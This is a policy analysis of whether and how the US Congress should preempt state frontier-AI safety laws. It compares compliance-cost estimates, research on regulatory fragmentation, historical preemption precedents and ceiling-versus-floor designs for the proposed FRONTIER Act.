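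Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. But he also made the least cautious assumption possible about how much of the economic gain state laws would prevent. If they prevented 5 percent of it, preemption would bring in about $28 billion over the decade. That figure would reflect the effect of all state AI laws, of which the frontier acts are a small part.

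Six months earlier, Wagener had estimated the savings at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The later estimate differs because he changed two economic assumptions, not because of new information about what state laws cost. A lower figure for AI's effect on productivity reduced the procurement savings from $65 billion to $39 billion, and a different growth forecast raised the tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion.

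### The trillion-dollar privacy estimate

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, a 2022 paper, estimated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, businesses would pay $98 billion to $112 billion a year because of laws in states other than their own, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that wants Congress to preempt state privacy laws.

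ITIF counted the privacy restrictions each state adopted from 2003 to 2021. It added other states' restrictions at a reduced weight, giving more weight to states with more of the country's consumer and advertising business. It then adjusted the total for how heavily each industry relied on software and compared the result with industry profits. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. ITIF counted ten new restrictions in California's privacy law, so it estimated the law's cost within the state at 3.9 percent of $1.19 trillion in profits, or about $46 billion a year.

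ITIF's index would rise by the same amount whether Nevada copied a restriction word for word from California or wrote one that was incompatible with California's. The estimate therefore cannot show how much companies would save if one government imposed the same restrictions. ITIF controlled for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. If profits were lower in strict states for some other reason, the model could wrongly attribute the difference to their privacy laws.

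The 50-state scenario has not happened, either. ITIF assumed that 32 states would have laws by its fifth year. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted 20 by January 2026 and said most had followed Virginia's approach. He still considers the result a costly patchwork, mainly because of stricter states such as California and Maryland.

Even a perfect estimate of what differing state privacy laws cost businesses would be a poor guide to the cost of the frontier AI acts, because the two kinds of law cover different companies. California's privacy law covered any business in the state with more than $25 million in annual revenue, and some smaller ones that handled a lot of personal data. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

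### Evidence from federal agencies

Better evidence comes from research on companies that answer to several federal agencies. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) sorted the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics. They measured how widely each topic was spread among agencies and used companies' annual reports to see which topics mattered to each company.

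Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that when a company became more exposed to fragmented regulation, its overhead costs tended to rise the next year, while its productivity, profits and growth fell. Fragmentation could in principle have helped companies, since one with several regulators might play them off against one another or follow the most lenient. The study controlled for the amount of regulation, so the results do not simply reflect the effect of having more rules.

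The effects on each company were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation, roughly enough to move a company from the middle of the range to the top sixth, went with an increase in overhead of 3.8 percent of a standard deviation. If overhead followed a bell curve, that would move a company from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd. Fewer companies also entered fragmented industries, and more left.

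The paper also compares repetition with inconsistency. Two agencies impose more work if one wants pollution reported in metric units and the other in imperial units than if both accept the same form. Agencies that write a document together are less likely to contradict each other. The link between fragmentation and overhead was about a fifth weaker for companies whose business mainly involved topics on which agencies usually wrote documents together. Most of the cost remained despite this coordination, so repetition may be more expensive than the 10 per state in my example suggests.

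The research covers federal agencies and publicly traded companies, and it measures coordination crudely. Three states that share statutory text resemble agencies that write rules together, which suggests that the frontier acts should cost developers less than uncoordinated rules would. But separate agencies enforce those acts, and they may not stay coordinated. The paper's estimate of the size of the effect can't be applied here, because nobody has placed three state AI laws on its scale of fragmentation.

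### What compliance costs

Trade groups also cite figures for the cost of AI rules in general. ACT | The App Association cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22 percent of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. That percentage includes the cost of complying with even one set of rules, so it does not isolate the cost of a second or third. It would also be misleading for a frontier model. It would put compliance at $17 million for a $100 million project and $172 million for a $1 billion project, but a safety framework does not take ten times as long to write because the model cost ten times as much.

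The Chamber's figures don't show what a frontier law would cost. Crenshaw cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. That projection concerned the discrimination law that Colorado later replaced, so nobody can now check it against results.

To measure the cost of fragmentation, a developer would have to separate what it spends on SB 53 from what the New York and Illinois acts add, and exclude work it already does voluntarily or for European regulators. The New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so company accounts cannot show the full cost of following all three laws before then.

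If New York and Illinois together added $5 million a year to a developer's costs, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line and 0.025 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A cost of this size could be a nuisance to either company but would be unlikely to drive it out of a state. An order to change a model or stop offering it could cost far more, but none of the three acts now gives a state that power.

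### Small companies

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company with twenty employees may need the same legal advice as one with twenty thousand. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that large companies can manage differing state laws while startups with little capital cannot, and suggests that this may explain why Anthropic supports regulation. Schruers made a similar argument at the December panel, adding that some services could withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

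The argument is sound for laws that cover small companies. ITIF estimated that businesses with fewer than 50 workers would bear about a fifth of the costs that state privacy laws impose on out-of-state businesses. In the published version of their paper, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that fragmented regulation makes small firms more likely to leave an industry, although even the small firms in their sample are publicly traded.

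The frontier acts exclude most small companies. A startup that builds a legal research tool on someone else's model has not trained a frontier model, so it has no duties under the acts. Anthropic cited SB 53's exemption for smaller companies as one of the law's merits in explaining its support. A startup might pay slightly more for access to a model if the developer passed on its compliance costs, but those costs would be spread over all the developer's customers.

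A few frontier developers have less than $500 million in revenue and so have only the lighter duties. If a developer's revenue rises above $500 million, it must meet the heavier requirements of all three states at once, apart from any grace period. Among the companies that the acts cover in full, fixed costs are still hardest on the smallest.

The group of developers covered could also change. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the thresholds for limiting the law's scope but warns that a fixed computing threshold will become a less accurate measure of the capabilities it is meant to capture. More efficient training would let powerful models fall below the threshold. If computing power also became cheaper, more companies could afford to cross it, although the revenue test would still exempt the smaller ones from the heaviest duties. If states updated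 their thresholds at different times, a developer might count as a frontier developer in one state but not in another.

### The cost of not knowing

Companies also have to prepare for rules that do not exist yet. Suppose a developer plans to build a $40 million system for detecting incidents. A one-in-four chance that a new state definition will force it to rebuild half the system adds an expected rebuilding cost of $5 million, even before any legislature has acted. The developer might reasonably delay the system, which would undermine the purpose of a safety law.

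Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that fragmentation was harmful in notices as well as in final rules, and they argue that companies have to spend money keeping up with rules that are not yet final. The bill counts are therefore somewhat relevant, because someone has to read the bills. But reading a bill that never passes costs much less than complying with a law, and developers can ignore some bills, such as one to fund wildfire forecasting.

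Forecasts that the frontier acts would diverge have not been accurate so far. In 2025 the Reason Foundation warned that states were taking different approaches, noting that New York's bill used training costs as well as computing power to decide which models it covered. New York then adopted California's thresholds, and so did Illinois.

This may not last. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline that officials recommended in November 2026, developers could meet all three states' normal deadlines by reporting within 48 hours. Safety standards written by the states would be harder to meet all at once. For example, California might require a developer to keep detailed records of dangerous test results while another state required it to delete them.

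Audits could also become expensive even if state rules don't conflict. Utah legislators are considering whether to require them, and California officials have proposed licensing auditors and perhaps assigning evaluations to them. In the earlier example, one audit cost 8, so a developer would pay 40 if five states each required their own auditor to examine the same controls. States could avoid most of that cost by accepting one another's audits. Schruers told the December panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Common standards would make it easier for one audit to serve several states.

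## Which forms of federal preemption the evidence supports

If several states each required their own audit, Congress could ban state audits, replace them with a federal one, or make every state accept an audit done for another. A ban would save developers the most money, but it would cancel the audits Illinois plans to begin in 2028, the country's only trial of mandatory audits. Since 2025, proposals in Congress have narrowed from a ban on nearly all state AI laws to a bill about three kinds of rules for developers.

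### From a moratorium to a floor

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and no federal rule to replace them. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how supporters tried to save the moratorium in the Senate by renaming it a "temporary pause", exempting laws that apply to AI only incidentally, cutting it to five years and tying it to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing it. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, credits the amendment to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee (*The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025).

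House Republicans then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Their party was divided. Semafor's *Debatable* quoted Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who wanted a national standard that would be "a floor" and leave states free to go further.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, and asked other agencies to consider withholding grants, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that an order cannot repeal a state law, and the White House soon went back to Congress.

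The Trump administration's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States would keep their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. That month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would override state laws only where they conflict with it (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*).

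On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, the first detailed proposal to exchange federal rules for preemption. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and submit to an audit every six months. These duties would have expired along with the preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

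DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three frontier AI laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned a floor built by the states "into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year preemption.

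Obernolte and Trahan then broke the draft into smaller bills. They introduced the frontier safety rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December.

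The midterm elections changed those plans. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

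As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so Trahan would have to introduce hers again. Senate Democrats would then need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and the bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Keith reported that at a panel on December 1, neither Alan Butler nor Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

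### What section 9(b) would override

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, section 9(b), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The clause has no expiry date in the introduced text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). States would keep their generally applicable laws, most rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and control over what state agencies buy.

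The sponsors evidently meant "new" to cover more than the obligations a state adopts after the federal act, because their summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026)). A lawyer could still argue that the word covers only those later obligations. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas.

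The bill improves on the state laws in at least one way, by defining a critical safety incident to include any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is killed or injured. On a natural reading, the bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

But section 9(b) would also remove some state duties without replacing them with federal ones. The bill requires a framework and a compliance audit only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. If a frontier developer had $600 million in annual revenue and had spent $800 million on AI over those three years, all three state laws would require it to have a framework, and Illinois's would also require an audit. The FRONTIER Act would require neither and would prevent states from requiring them.

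The timing leaves another gap. Section 9(b) would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its framework rule that day, but the federal rule might not bind anyone until March 1, 2028. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute otherwise praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until "their federal replacements are ready".

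### Airlines, food labels and cars

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually preempted state rules on new technologies for one of three reasons: to prevent conflicting laws in a national industry, to restrain an outlier state (as it did with Vermont's food labels), or to use federal expertise. Congress has rarely barred states from regulating a whole subject, and it has normally replaced state rules with a federal one. They also note that the Supreme Court requires preemption to accompany a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. A moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them would therefore be unusual and open to legal challenge.

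The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a weak precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws. Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while reducing its own regulation of the same things, because it had decided that competition would serve passengers better. By then it had been regulating air travel for decades, and, as Bullock points out, the act left alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium mostly promised that Congress would write rules for AI later, rather than claiming that AI needed none.

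Nutrition labelling is a closer match for the FRONTIER Act. In the late 1980s many states were considering food-labelling bills, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. State leaders feared that it would be weak and that distant officials would not enforce it. Congress set tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act likewise lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

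Congress took a third approach with cars, overriding state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967 but allowing California to seek a waiver. California had set the country's first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers treated the state as a special case until New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits too, and then asked for national standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers had learned to live with two standards, California's and everyone else's, but not with more.

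A carmaker can build one version of a car for California and another for Ohio, but the main duties on a frontier AI developer cover the whole company. The state with the waiver would therefore set the rule for the country whenever its rule was stricter.

Bullock concludes from this history that Congress should preempt narrow, well-understood kinds of state law, match the preemption to the federal rules it adopts, and revisit the subject as the technology changes. Under this approach, a federal transparency requirement for frontier developers would override state transparency laws but not state rules on self-driving cars. He would accept wider preemption alongside a more comprehensive federal scheme. His best evidence is electricity, which cities regulated first. States took over from 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency power over interstate wholesale sales. Congress could not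 sensibly have drawn that line in the 1880s, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers.

### How long a ceiling should last

Those precedents developed slowly. Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 and waited twenty years to bar state rules on fares. SB 53, by comparison, had been in force for less than eight months when legislators learned that it did not cover a major loss of control. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock similarly notes that three years before he wrote, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. He suggests that a two-year preemption period might be short enough.

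AI is developing quickly, which supports Bullock's warning against settling the question early but makes his remedy of repeated adjustment harder to carry out. Congress would have to keep passing laws, and he concedes that a polarised Congress may find this harder than its predecessors did. An agency could make some of the adjustments instead. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, but could not lower them. If better training methods made it possible to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them.

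A ceiling that expires sets a date for the next adjustment, but a very short one would expire before anyone had learned much. Suppose Congress enacted a two-year ceiling on July 1, 2027, with the FRONTIER Act's timetable for audits. Developers would have until July 2028 to hire their first auditors, so Congress would have at most one round of results when the ceiling expired in July 2029. A third year would give it perhaps two. The six-monthly audits in the June draft would produce more evidence in the same time but cost more. Starting the period when the federal duties begin, rather than when the president signs the bill, would help more than adding a year and would also close the gap between state and federal enforcement.

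The number of years before a federal ceiling expires probably matters less than what happens if Congress does nothing, which is the most common outcome. A permanent ceiling stays in place even when it is outdated, whereas one that expires returns authority to the states unless developers who prefer a national rule persuade Congress to renew it. A moratorium without a federal rule creates the worst incentives, because the companies it favours have no reason to want the legislation that its supporters promise.

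### Six designs compared

| Design | What anyone can learn | Protection for people in other states | Cost to developers | If the national rule is a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rule | Nothing from state rules | None from state or federal rules aimed at AI | Lowest | There is no rule, and no state can supply one |
| Permanent ceiling | Results of the federal rule | Covers everyone, and stops a strict state from imposing costs elsewhere | One set of duties | It lasts until Congress changes it |
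| Ceiling that expires | Results of the federal rule, then of state rules | As above, until it expires | One set of duties, then possibly more | It lasts until the expiry date |
| Floor | Results of the federal rule and of stricter state rules | Covers everyone, but a strict state can impose costs elsewhere | Federal duties plus state additions | States can strengthen a weak rule but not relax a harsh one |
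| Compliance with one law accepted under another | Little, if every company picks the same law | As good as the weakest law that qualifies | Close to one set of duties | Companies can avoid it if another law qualifies |
| One state allowed to differ | Results of one alternative | Covers everyone, but one state can impose costs elsewhere | At most two sets of duties | One state can strengthen a weak rule |

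None of these designs gives researchers a state unaffected by the rules to use for comparison, because developers mostly act the same way everywhere. A federal floor still lets a state try something no government has tried, and lets others learn from the result. Congress could get similar knowledge under a ceiling if it told the agency to vary audits among companies, but no federal proposal published so far includes such a plan.

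A state duty stricter than the federal one would fare very differently under the six designs. Illinois's present audit is no stricter than the one in the FRONTIER Act, since both are yearly and check whether a developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers the federal bill goes further, because a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough. Suppose instead that Congress enacts only the yearly compliance audit, at $8 million per developer, and that Illinois also requires auditors to run their own tests on the developer's models, for another $4 million.

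Under a moratorium with no federal rule, the developer pays nothing and nobody has to check its work. A permanent ceiling keeps the $8 million federal audit but cancels the Illinois tests, so nobody finds out whether those tests would have caught anything. A ceiling that expires after three years has the same effect until then, when Illinois can begin its tests unless Congress renews the ceiling. If the federal duties expire on the same day, as they would have under the June draft, only the Illinois audit remains.

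Under a federal floor, both duties apply. The developer pays $12 million if one auditor can do all the work, and $20 million if Illinois requires a second auditor who repeats the federal audit before running the tests. People in Ohio also benefit from the tests, and may pay part of the cost through higher prices.

When governments accept compliance with one another's laws, the effect depends on which government has to accept the other's audit. If Illinois has to accept the federal audit, every developer can choose the $8 million federal version, and the Illinois tests stay in law but no developer has to run them. If the federal agency accepts the stricter Illinois audit, the developer pays $12 million and files one report. The second arrangement is safer because it removes repeated work and keeps the protection.

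If Congress allowed one state to differ, it would probably choose California, as it did in 1967. The Illinois tests would then be void, and California requires no audit. To preserve the useful experiment, Congress would have to know in advance which state would devise it.

### The case for a ceiling

Model development is a national industry, and Bullock agrees with Fu and Phillips-Robins that the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating. Federal agencies can hire specialists more easily than fifty state offices, and they can compare a developer's tests with classified information about who is trying to build biological weapons. Even Fiefia, who used the phrase "laboratories of democracy" at the December panel, said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

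These are good reasons to have a federal rule, but they do not show that Illinois should be barred from adding to it. A federal scientist who knows more about pathogens than anyone in Springfield can do the same job whether or not Illinois requires an extra test. Federal expertise justifies a ceiling only if the state's addition itself does harm, for example by making a developer publish details that would help an attacker.

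The better argument for a ceiling is political. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that major preemption laws tend to pass when people who want regulation strike a deal with an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule. The FRONTIER Act shows what such a deal might include. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for noncompliance. No state has that power now. The country may well be better off with such a law, even if passing it means that Illinois cannot add to the audits.

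A floor would make the deal harder to strike, and Obernolte's failure to sign on to Trahan's revision is some evidence of this. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the original bill because it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But AI companies have less to fear from state law than food manufacturers did in the 1980s. They face three state acts that mostly agree, and the leading developers supported two of them, so it is unclear how much industry would give up for a ceiling, or whether it would fight a federal law that lacked one.

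### The case for a floor

A federal duty protects people only if federal officials enforce it. The administration that would enforce the FRONTIER Act has spent a year trying to stop state AI regulation. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as they can with food labels, would partly address this concern. But under the bill's section on outside verification, a state's lawsuit would pause if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations. A slow federal case could then delay a stronger state case for years.

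State enforcement also cannot repair a rule that leaves something out. Suppose a federal law contains a gap that costs the country $100 million a year in expected harm. Under a floor, a state closes it after one year. Under a permanent ceiling, Congress takes five. Under a ceiling that expires after three years, the states close it on the day they regain their authority. On the other side, suppose state additions cost each of eight developers $5 million a year, or $40 million in all, for as long as states may impose them. If *q* is the chance that the federal law contains such a gap, the expected costs over five years are, in millions of dollars:

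- permanent ceiling: 500*q*
- ceiling that expires: 300*q* + 80
- floor: 100*q* + 200

The permanent ceiling is cheapest when *q* is below 40 percent, the expiring ceiling when it is between 40 and 60 percent, and the floor when it is above 60 percent. If the gap cost $1 billion a year instead of $100 million, the floor would be cheapest whenever *q* was above 6 percent. If the gap still cost $100 million but state additions cost ten times as much, the floor would never be cheapest.

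All of these numbers are invented, and they assume that the states' additions are otherwise harmless, but they show what the two sides would have to disagree about. The limited evidence so far favours the floor for the duties now in force. California's definition of an incident failed in its first year, the FRONTIER Act's coverage rules already contain a gap, and nobody has shown that the state acts cost developers much. The Hugging Face case is only one failure, though.

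Supporters of a floor seldom mention that it lets states correct a federal rule that is too weak but not one that is too harsh. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation more than safety requires. If Congress made the same mistake with AI, a developer in Texas would have to obey the federal rule even if Texas disagreed with it. Congress could deal with this by combining a floor with an expiry date on the federal duties.

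### Who decides that a state law is "more protective"

Broadband Breakfast raised this question about Trahan's revision, and the answer depends on text that she had not released. The stricter law is easy to identify when two laws differ in only one respect, such as a 48-hour and a 72-hour deadline for the same report. It is harder to identify if federal law requires a report of every loss of control within 72 hours, while a state law requires one within 24 hours but only when somebody is hurt. A judge who compares the laws clause by clause would uphold the state's deadline for injuries, but one who compares them as a whole might find the entire state law preempted because it covers fewer incidents.

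People sometimes disagree about whether a state rule protects the public better than the federal one. For example, a federal rule might let developers redact the results of dangerous-capability tests, while a state requires them to publish the results in full so that outsiders can check them. Developers would reply that full publication helps attackers and that the federal rule is therefore safer, and either side could be right about a particular test.

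Whoever decides which state laws stand will have considerable power. If states need a federal agency's permission, as California does for car emissions, an administration that dislikes state AI laws can refuse it. If state laws stand until a court strikes them down, a company that objects has to sue and prove its case, which protects the states but leaves everyone uncertain for longer. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed the June draft warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. They were writing about the three-year freeze, but a vaguely worded floor would invite the same lawsuits.

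Congress could avoid most of these disputes by comparing duties one at a time and listing in the statute what counts as stricter, such as a shorter deadline, a wider definition of an incident, or more frequent audits. At the December panel, Butler proposed instead that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts override only state laws that directly conflict with the federal one. This would spare judges from ranking laws by how protective they are, but it would also leave in place state duties that duplicate federal ones, and so keep much of the paperwork that developers complain about.

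### Different designs for different duties

Congress can choose a different form of preemption for each kind of rule. For disclosure, incident reports and audits, the evidence supports a federal floor that states can add to. State additions to these duties cost little relative to the size of the companies, and the rules have already needed correcting. Congress could reduce duplicate reporting by having developers file one federal report that goes to every state that wants it, which the FRONTIER Act's opt-in for attorneys general already partly provides. A temporary ceiling would be a reasonable second choice if a federal law could not pass without one, provided that it took effect only when the federal duties did and covered only the companies subject to them.

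A state order to change or withdraw a model could do far more harm than an audit, because an unjustified shutdown ordered by one state could deprive the whole country of the model. Federal officials are also more likely to have the security information that such a decision needs. If Congress creates a federal power to suspend dangerous models, it has a good case for barring states from using a similar power. If Congress does not create one, a state's power may be the only one available.

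Section 9(b) would do nearly the opposite. It would override state rules on disclosure, reporting and audits, but the three subjects it covers do not include state orders to suspend a model, one of the powers California officials proposed in November. Another clause makes the federal emergency procedure exclusive, but only for federal officials. A court might still find that a state order obstructed the federal scheme. Trahan's floor would protect the cheaper state rules, but it could also protect state shutdown orders unless her final text limits them.
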